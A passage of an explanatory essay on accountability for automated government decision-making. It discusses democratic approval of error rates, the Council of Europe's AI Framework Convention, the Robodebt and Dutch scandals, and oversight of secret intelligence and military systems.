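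The public and its representatives can decide whether a 5% error rate is acceptable, who should bear the errors and whether nationality should count, all without reading code. But they need someone independent to check that the error rate really is 5%. Green's second stage would therefore be weak without expert auditors, whom small towns would probably have to share.

A majority may also approve something cruel. Morrison presented himself as a "welfare cop", so he probably didn't expect this to lose votes, and a public vote in 2015 might well have favoured a crackdown on people accused of cheating. Democratic approval protects unpopular minorities least, so the legal limits in the first stage have to hold even when the second stage favours the agency. Green's proposal is still considerably better than relying on a reviewer at the end, because it gives the decision to people who can refuse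 the whole system.

### The Council of Europe's convention

An international treaty now contains several of the same commitments. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. Governments that join must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. More specifically, they must:

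- identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and consider whether to ban some uses
- require records of systems that could significantly affect human rights, and give the people affected enough information to contest decisions
- provide an effective way to complain to an authority
- set up independent oversight of compliance
- report regularly to a conference of the member governments

These duties apply to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, each government may apply the convention's rules or choose different measures that achieve the same purpose. No court enforces the convention and no body can fine a government for breaking it, so the convention's force depends mainly on national law and on criticism from other members.

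A government that followed the convention faithfully might still have built Robodebt, which divided one number by another. The convention covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and its drafters wanted to leave out simple traditional software. The Dutch risk model would almost certainly fall within the definition, but the rule that turned a small discrepancy into a year's debt would not. To prevent such failures, a government should apply the convention's commitments to automated decisions in general, not only to AI.

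The convention excludes national defence. It also does not require governments to apply it to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law, including human rights, and democratic institutions. An intelligence agency would remain bound by the right to privacy, for example, but would not have to meet the convention's own requirements on records and complaints, without which people would find it difficult to use their rights.

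The convention opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the European Union were among those that signed within a year, but no signatory ratified it in that time. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. Governments that signed have no duty to carry out the convention's measures until they ratify it and it takes effect.

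### When the system is secret

All three scandals came to light because victims knew something had happened to them. They received a demand or lost money, then found a lawyer or a journalist. A person marked as a security risk by a secret system may notice only that a visa does not arrive or that the police keep stopping their car, and they cannot contest a decision they do not know about.

Robodebt also shows how much harm a little secrecy can do. The tribunal that first heard social security appeals did not routinely publish its decisions, so a claimant could win without later claimants learning that the argument had worked. The Royal Commission recommended publishing the important decisions and repealing the law that exempts Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests, so that officials would need a specific reason to withhold each document. The government rejected the repeal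 but accepted the Commission's other recommendations, at least in principle.

Outsiders with security clearance have to scrutinize intelligence agencies in place of the public. The Netherlands has an independent committee that must approve many intelligence operations in advance and another that reviews the agencies' work. In the United States, congressional committees and inspectors general do some of this work. These bodies can read documents that no journalist will see, but they are small and usually depend on the agency to show them the relevant ones. Their expertise is mostly legal, so they may be able to tell whether a search was lawful but not how often a model picks out the wrong person.

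A secret court can be too trusting if it hears only the government. From 2006 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court repeatedly approved a programme that collected the phone records of nearly everyone in the country. The public learned of it in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court heard both sides and ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme. Congress then let the secret court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases.

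Governments could adapt most of the ten commitments to secret systems without revealing methods to an enemy. An agency could publish that it uses AI to select people for investigation, along with the law that permits this, the responsible official and the number of people affected each year. It could give the logs and test results to a security-cleared body with its own engineers and the power to suspend the system. That body would have to look for errors itself by checking a random sample of cases, because few victims would complain. Agencies could tell people about a decision once secrecy no longer served a purpose, and compensate those they had wrongly harmed.

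Suppliers are poor substitutes for such a body. They may be unable to see what an agency does with their product, as Anthropic was unable to at the Pentagon, and a company that wants the next contract has little reason to report its customer. Military uses are even harder to check, because courts tend to defer to commanders and the people harmed often live in another country. If an AI system wrongly selects a foreign family's house as a target, the family cannot vote for or against the government responsible and will rarely be able to sue it.
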